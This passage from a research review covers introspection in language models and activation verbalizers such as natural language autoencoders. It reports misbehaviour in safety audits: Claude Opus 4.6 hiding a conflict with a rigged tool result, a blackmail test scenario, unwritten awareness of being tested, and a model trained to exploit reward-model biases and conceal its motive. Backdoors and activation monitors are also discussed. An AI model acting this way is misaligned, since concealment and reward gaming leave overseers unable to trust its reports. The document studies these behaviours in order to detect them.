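Restoring the gate heads to their uninjected outputs suppressed reports of a change, even when the router heads still supplied a location. A model can therefore contain information about where a change occurred and still answer that there was none. The circuit also explains how a report can be right about either whether a change occurred or where it occurred, but wrong about the other, as Llama's reports were with shuffled digits.

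An injection increased the router heads' attention to the token immediately after the altered word, which suggests that they used a trace the altered state had left there. They did not get the location from the altered word. Such a trace is enough for grounding, since a different earlier state would have left a different one, but this would not help with a state that left no trace.

Zou and colleagues argue that the models do more than detect anomalies, because random vectors of the same size produced no more reports than unaltered prompts did. But the comparison favours the concept vectors, because the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to locate, at settings they had tuned for concept vectors, and did not select among the random vectors. Comparing random vectors with unselected concepts would be fairer.

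### A default answer of "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced a different circuit in Gemma 3 27B. They injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, then asked Lindsey's question about an injected thought. The model reported an injection on about 39% of these trials and never reported one when nothing had been injected.

Certain features in the later layers promote the answer "No". Macar and colleagues also call these features gates, although they are in the MLPs and are not attention heads. They are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, each of which responds to certain kinds of disturbance. Together, these "evidence carriers" suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "Yes".

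To test this, the researchers reset 200 gates to their uninjected values during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their injected values on prompts without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Features that promote "Yes" made little difference in either test. The model apparently reports an injection because something has switched off its usual denial.

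The circuit also bears on the objection that some concept vectors only push the model towards "yes". If a single direction caused all detection, subtracting concept B from concept A might push the model towards "yes", but subtracting A from B would then push it away. Among pairs of concepts that the model detected well individually, both differences triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. A single "yes" direction cannot explain this result, although Macar and colleagues find that one direction accounts for part of the effect.

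Unlike Zou and colleagues, Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much. The difference may come from the task. Zou and colleagues altered one earlier word, so attention had to carry the information to the answer. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman point out in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling* that Macar and colleagues continued the injection while the model replied. Macar and colleagues' circuit therefore explains how a model reports a disturbance that is still present, and it may play a smaller part in reports on a past state.

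The default "no" seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In an OLMo model, false reports persisted after training on example replies and disappeared only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other.

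The same training can also hide detections. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3%. This makes a denial much more informative. If an investigator initially puts the probability of an injection at 50%, a "no" from the ordinary model lowers it only to 47%, while a "no" from the altered model lowers it to 28%.

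### Training a model to report

If models carry information they don't report, training might teach them to report it. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, tried this with DeepSeek-7B, injecting each concept only at the last token of the prompt. The model learned to write "I detect an injected thought about" and name the concept when there was an injection, and to deny detecting anything otherwise. The training covered 40 concepts, five wordings of the question and four injection strengths.

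Beforehand, the model detected and named the concept in one of 240 trials, and made four false reports in 60 trials without an injection. Afterwards, it named 17 of 20 new concepts (85%) at the best injection strength and made no false reports in 60 trials without an injection. At the highest strength, it still claimed a detection for 95% of the new concepts but named only 55% correctly, and often repeated itself.

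The model was not trained on the test concepts, so it must have learned some general way of turning a brief injection into a word. Fonseca Rivera does not claim that this involves metacognitive representation. The reply also began immediately after the altered token, so the delay between the state and the report was as short as possible.

Thompson and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B with much weaker injections, adding each concept vector at its original size and only over the prompt. On 50 new concepts, the trained model distinguished injected from normal prompts every time. After further training to name the concepts, it gave the right word for 84.6% of injections. Some of its mistakes were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception".

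The researchers then tested whether either kind of training had improved other abilities. A model trained only to detect injections named the concept in 2.6% of injected trials, compared with 0% for the untrained model. When trials where the right answer was that there was no concept were also included, its accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 25.9% for the untrained model. Neither kind of training significantly improved the model's ability to represent a word more strongly when told to think about it while copying a sentence.

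The model trained to name concepts also failed when Thompson and colleagues asked about a concept's properties and told it not to name the concept. It answered "Popes" when asked whether "popes" were living or nonliving, and it called "concrete" living. When asked for the opposite of "champions", it answered "champions". They tried only six concepts for each question, so these results are suggestive at most. The model may also have failed because its training had rewarded it for naming the concept, which the new instructions forbade.

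Thompson and colleagues conclude that reporting injections may have little to do with a model of one's own mind. The trained reports can still be good evidence of injections, since a narrow detector can be accurate. But the lack of transfer is a problem for researchers who might hope that training a model on planted concepts, where they can score its reports because they know what they planted, would also make it report its ordinary states accurately. If naming a concept doesn't help a model report whether that concept is a living thing, there is little reason to expect the training to help it explain how it got from Dallas to Austin.

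### From planted states to ordinary ones

Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in an "unnatural setting", unlike any in training or use. Thompson and colleagues show that a trained model does not need an enlarged vector, but even a concept planted with a vector of the original size stands out from the conversation in a way that an ordinary middle step such as "Texas" does not. An ordinary middle step is also usually one of many things the model represents at the same position.

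In a preliminary experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used states that a network had produced by itself. A version of Qwen that had acquired harmful tendencies through further training processed the first exchange, and the original model then answered from the stored states. Answers to the question about interference shifted towards "yes" by an average of 0.8 points, while answers to questions with no agreed answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by 11.9. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not count this as detection, and the original model's answers gave no sign that it had detected another network's states.

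A follow-up to the prefill experiment provides better evidence for ordinary states. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models trained as assistants largely settle on a topic before writing the first word of a reply to an open-ended request. If someone prefills the start of a reply on a different topic, the model becomes less certain about each following word. The chosen topic is an earlier state that nobody planted, and it affects what comes later.

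They also asked models whether someone had prefilled a reply. When they swapped the stored states of the user's turn with those from a different ordinary prompt, the model's answer could change, and in one direction of the swap it changed for all eight subjects they tried. The answer therefore depended on earlier states of a kind that arise in normal use. However, the swap created a mismatch between the stored states and the visible text that would not occur in normal use, and the models were asked only whether the reply was their own, not how they had arrived at it.

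The model's loss of certainty after a foreign prefill and its later verdict rely on different mechanisms. G. and Lindsey found that the mechanism behind the verdict operates only just before the model answers the question. When a model disowns a reply, it is therefore probably comparing the reply at that point with states it stored before the reply began, rather than remembering that the words seemed wrong when they appeared.

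## Training models to put activations into words

A model that answers questions about its own earlier states has to retrieve them first, and its answers may deny a disturbance that researchers can detect in its middle layers. Researchers can avoid both problems by recording an activation during the original processing and giving it to an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. They then know which layer and word the description concerns, and the description doesn't depend on the original model's own report.

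But the verbalizer is also a language model, usually a copy of the one it describes, called the target. If it can tell from an activation that the text mentions Dallas, it can write "Texas" from its own knowledge of geography, whether or not the target represented Texas.

### Training on questions with known answers

The most direct way to train a verbalizer is to ask it questions about activations and correct its answers. This requires activations whose content is already known. LatentQA, a training set by Pan and colleagues, takes them from conversations in which an instruction determines what the assistant will do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. Researchers insert the target's activations into the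 verbalizer's first layer, as if they were words, and ask how the assistant engages the user. They train the verbalizer to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

Karvonen and colleagues call such question-answering models activation oracles. They found that oracles answer better after training on a simpler task, in which the model receives one activation and writes out the words that came before it.

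Nobody knows the right answer for what a model represents midway through an ordinary reply, so researchers can only hope that training on instructions carries over. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on the LatentQA data, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also guess from the question. If an investigator asks whether the target model represented the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes only because the question makes that plausible.

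### Describing oneself and describing another model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used experiments on the target model to determine the correct answers. In one task, they trained an explainer model to label features from Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the label for a feature that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris could be "city names". They tested the explainer on 1,550 new features and on whole activations, which combine many features.

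Existing labels were the standard for the new features. Whole activations have no labels, so another model used each description to predict how strongly the activation would match the words of a text. The score for whole activations is the correlation between these predictions and the measured values. The table gives both scores on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole activations |
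|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with an untrained translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five settings | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, because Llama 3.1 8B described its own activations far better than Qwen did, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative, described them about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The larger Llama needed an extra layer to translate the activations into its own format, and pre-training that layer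 nearly tripled the model's score on whole activations.

Similar activations also made learning faster. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24 to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

In another task, the explainer had to predict the result of activation patching. For example, the target model processes "Paris is the capital of" with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were completely correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B's predictions about Qwen. Without training, Qwen's predictions about itself were correct 5.0% of the time.

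The gap was larger for planted hints. The explainer saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to predict what the target would answer without it. Qwen was right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change on only 8.6% of questions, although the researchers had arranged for about half the answers to change.

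Training therefore corrected much of the failure to recognise the influence of hints, at least for predictions of this kind. But the explainer received no activations in the hint task. Qwen could have predicted the target's answer by working through the question again without the hint, and would naturally make the same mistakes. Such recomputation is evidence of how the model tends to respond to a hint, not of what it represented on one occasion.

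### Passing the tests without the activations

If the best verbalizer is a close relative of the target, it also shares the target's knowledge, so a correct description may come from the target's activations or from what the verbalizer already knows. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026). They used six sets of questions from earlier work on verbalizers, about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

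A verbalizer trained on LatentQA received Llama 3.1 8B's activations for a text and answered 64% of the questions correctly. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the text instead also answered 64% correctly. For Ministral, another model of the same size, the verbalizer scored 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. Correct answers to these questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer found anything in the activations that wasn't in the text.

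The researchers also showed how a verbalizer could use the original text without being given it. They trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstruction used activations from every word, Llama's average score was again 64%.

To separate what each model had learned, the researchers invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies. The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the names. After the shuffling, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned, so it was apparently inferring the answers from the names. When the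 names and attributes were both made up, none of its answers were right.

The opposite arrangement produced false positives. A verbalizer trained on the invented biographies read activations from a target that had never seen them. It still gave the correct attribute 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, although the target could not have represented it. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so the lowest figure could be due to chance, but the highest probably isn't.

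Part of the failure may come from the activations rather than the verbalizer. In a related test with at most ten values per attribute, a probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38% of the time. A fact can be stored in the target and still be hard to read from the activations that researchers examine. The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, and Millicent Li and colleagues leave open whether larger verbalizers would be more faithful.

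They suggest testing verbalizers on inputs that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently. Suppose a target had learned that Dallas is in Oklahoma and its verbalizer had not. A description that mentioned Oklahoma would then be good evidence of what the target represented, because the verbalizer would write "Texas" from its own knowledge.

### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a way to train a verbalizer without knowing what any activation contains. Their natural language autoencoder has two models, both made from copies of the target. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, the description must have carried much of the information in the original.

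Training has to begin with examples, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation from a middle layer. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 short pieces of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's guesses from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

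Then they used reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes it more likely to write those from which the reconstructor comes closest to the original. The reconstructor learns at the same time to rebuild activations from the verbalizer's latest descriptions. The score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

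Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one, $\bar h$ is the average of all activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many examples. A score of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means a perfect match. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from Claude's guesses and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

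The descriptions also became more informative about facts the researchers could check, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all of these tests. They use the tests to compare autoencoders, so the results don't answer the criticism from ICML.

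### Why a good match can come with a false text

The training does not reward true statements, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, in which the reconstructor decodes words differently from how a human would read them. In early runs that skipped Claude's guesses, some descriptions became garbled even as the score rose.

The finished autoencoders showed little sign of such a code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points, or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

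A description can be literally false and still help the reconstructor. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer claimed that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which it did not. That title is still a good clue that the text concerns Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened the match more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those on a related subject worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

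The verbalizer was wrong more often when its claims were more specific. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its general themes, 28% of claims about particular people, places or works, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and give little weight to details that appear only once.

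Other researchers tested how much the autoencoder depends on Claude's initial guesses by training several versions on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. For one version, they added to every guess a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

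In another version, they asked Claude for false guesses. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, almost as high as the normal one's 0.70, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. The normal one's claims were also mostly false. During reinforcement learning, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.70 while its share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a true description. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder scored only 0.61, yet its claims were true far more often than those of the Qwen versions, though the two groups judged claims differently. The Qwen tests also used a small model and little training data, so larger autoencoders may depend less on their initial guesses. False guesses may also have worked well because they still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of a description about the last word contributes most to the match.

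All of these error rates are for claims about the text, which anyone can check. The error rate could be higher or lower for claims that can't be checked directly, such as "the model suspects a trick".

### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used autoencoders in 2026 to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such conversation, the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different foreign language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language that the model later used and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

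The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone because the prediction about the training data could have been wrong. The English text gave no hint of Russian, so the verbalizer could hardly have inferred it from the text.

In another case, a user asked for a sum whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and that the model drew more on this early answer than on the tool's result.

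The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. Someone who asked the model afterwards might also get the word "deception" without learning when the idea appeared.

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the target's activation. With a strong enough addition, the line stopped ending in "rabbit" and ended in "mouse" or "house" about half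 the time. This shows that the edited words can steer the model, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because a strong push towards "mouse" might change the rhyme however the model had planned it.

An experiment with numbers is more convincing because the edit did not name the new answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the difference at one token, the model gave odd numbers more often. This had more effect than adding a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public service.

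### Whether the model believed that it was being tested

The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without writing so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, it chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but a description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

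To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had another model check the descriptions of those tokens for references to a test. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. They counted a transcript as test-aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding were test-aware, compared with 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

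The rate of test awareness was above 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%) also counted as test-aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, for example turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate of test awareness in the descriptions fell or stayed the same for all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

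They also added a vector for "being tested" to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. In all six evaluations where they tried both, suspicion of a test appeared more often in the descriptions when they added the vector and less often when they subtracted it. This held even on exam questions for which the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

Comparing tests with real conversations, or rewriting the prompts, does not rule out inference by the verbalizer. If an activation encodes that the text is a multiple-choice chemistry question, a verbalizer that can recognize benchmark questions may add that the text is part of an evaluation, even if the target model did not represent this. More realistic wording would also make the verbalizer less likely to infer it. Changing the activations is a better check because it shows that the descriptions respond to a state associated with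 being tested. But adding a strong vector does not show that the target had the same state in an ordinary run. The effect of subtracting the vector is more relevant because it suggests that the descriptions depended partly on something already in the activations.

The percentages do not measure degrees of belief. With 50 chances per transcript, a verbalizer that wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss suspicion that the model puts in writing. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned a test. The sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where it did so, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test.

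The researchers considered asking the model afterwards whether the conversation had been a test. They preferred the autoencoder because a model questioned later can combine clues that it had not put together at the time. A verbalizer given one activation has less to infer from, though it can still draw on its own knowledge.

### Finding a hidden motive

Another of Anthropic's tests used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed the supposed biases of the systems that score models during training. The researchers had then trained the model to exploit many of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. An AI auditor had to discover why the model behaved this way. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15% of the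 time, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. This does not matter for an audit, which aims to find out what the model has learned. But it weakens the descriptions as evidence of what was active during a particular reply, since the verbalizer could have mentioned the study from its own knowledge. However, autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not mention the scoring systems. This counts against that explanation, because the choice of layer should have mattered less if the verbalizer were only repeating what it knew.

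### Which states a model can put into words

An autoencoder's verbalizer receives a whole activation, but experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggest that the target's own reports draw on much less of it. They gave each word in the model's vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to write that word, the same kind of direction that Zahedi and colleagues used for "Texas". The J-space is their name for the set of states that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

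They then made concept vectors the way Lindsey had made the one for "bread", and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 or 7% of the vector's variance. They repeated the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 thinks of a sport or another kind of item and names it, this time using only one part of the vectors at a time to swap its choice for another item, and scaling the changes to the same size. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space parts and 5% with the remainders. When they also stopped the change made with the remainders from reaching the J-space in later layers, the new item was never among the top five.

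The directions come from words that the model tends to write, so their effect on its reports is unsurprising. The small effect of the rest of the vector is more informative, because that part contained most of the concept's variance. A model may therefore represent something in detail without being able to report it.

The task also affects what enters the J-space. In one experiment, the model was asked one of two questions before reading a passage. When it had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the leading words in the J-space anywhere in the passage. When it had to name the part of speech, "adjective" was among them at three positions.

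This complicates questions asked afterwards, because they cannot change what the model has already stored. If someone asks about the part of speech only later, the model may well answer "adjective" correctly, but it will have to work out the label from other information it stored. The answer would be true of the earlier processing even though the label was not there at the time.

The same applies to information that a model uses automatically. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of regular length, it broke the new lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions that represent numbers had no effect on the breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered 46. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed its answer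 to 65.

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small share of brain activity becomes available for report and reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the J-space and the human global workspace. The experiments on reports do not depend on that comparison.

The method for reading the J-space covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses. A concept missing from the original readings may therefore still have been in a form the model could report.

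Trained verbalizers might recover some of what the target cannot report, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be impossible to put into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Other methods might detect the trigger in the activations even if no verbalizer could describe it.

### Monitors that read activations

Running an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which tokens to examine.

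Demand for such tools is growing because newer models put less of their reasoning in writing. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. When Anthropic introduced autoencoders in May, it called them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training and said its researchers try to confirm their findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.
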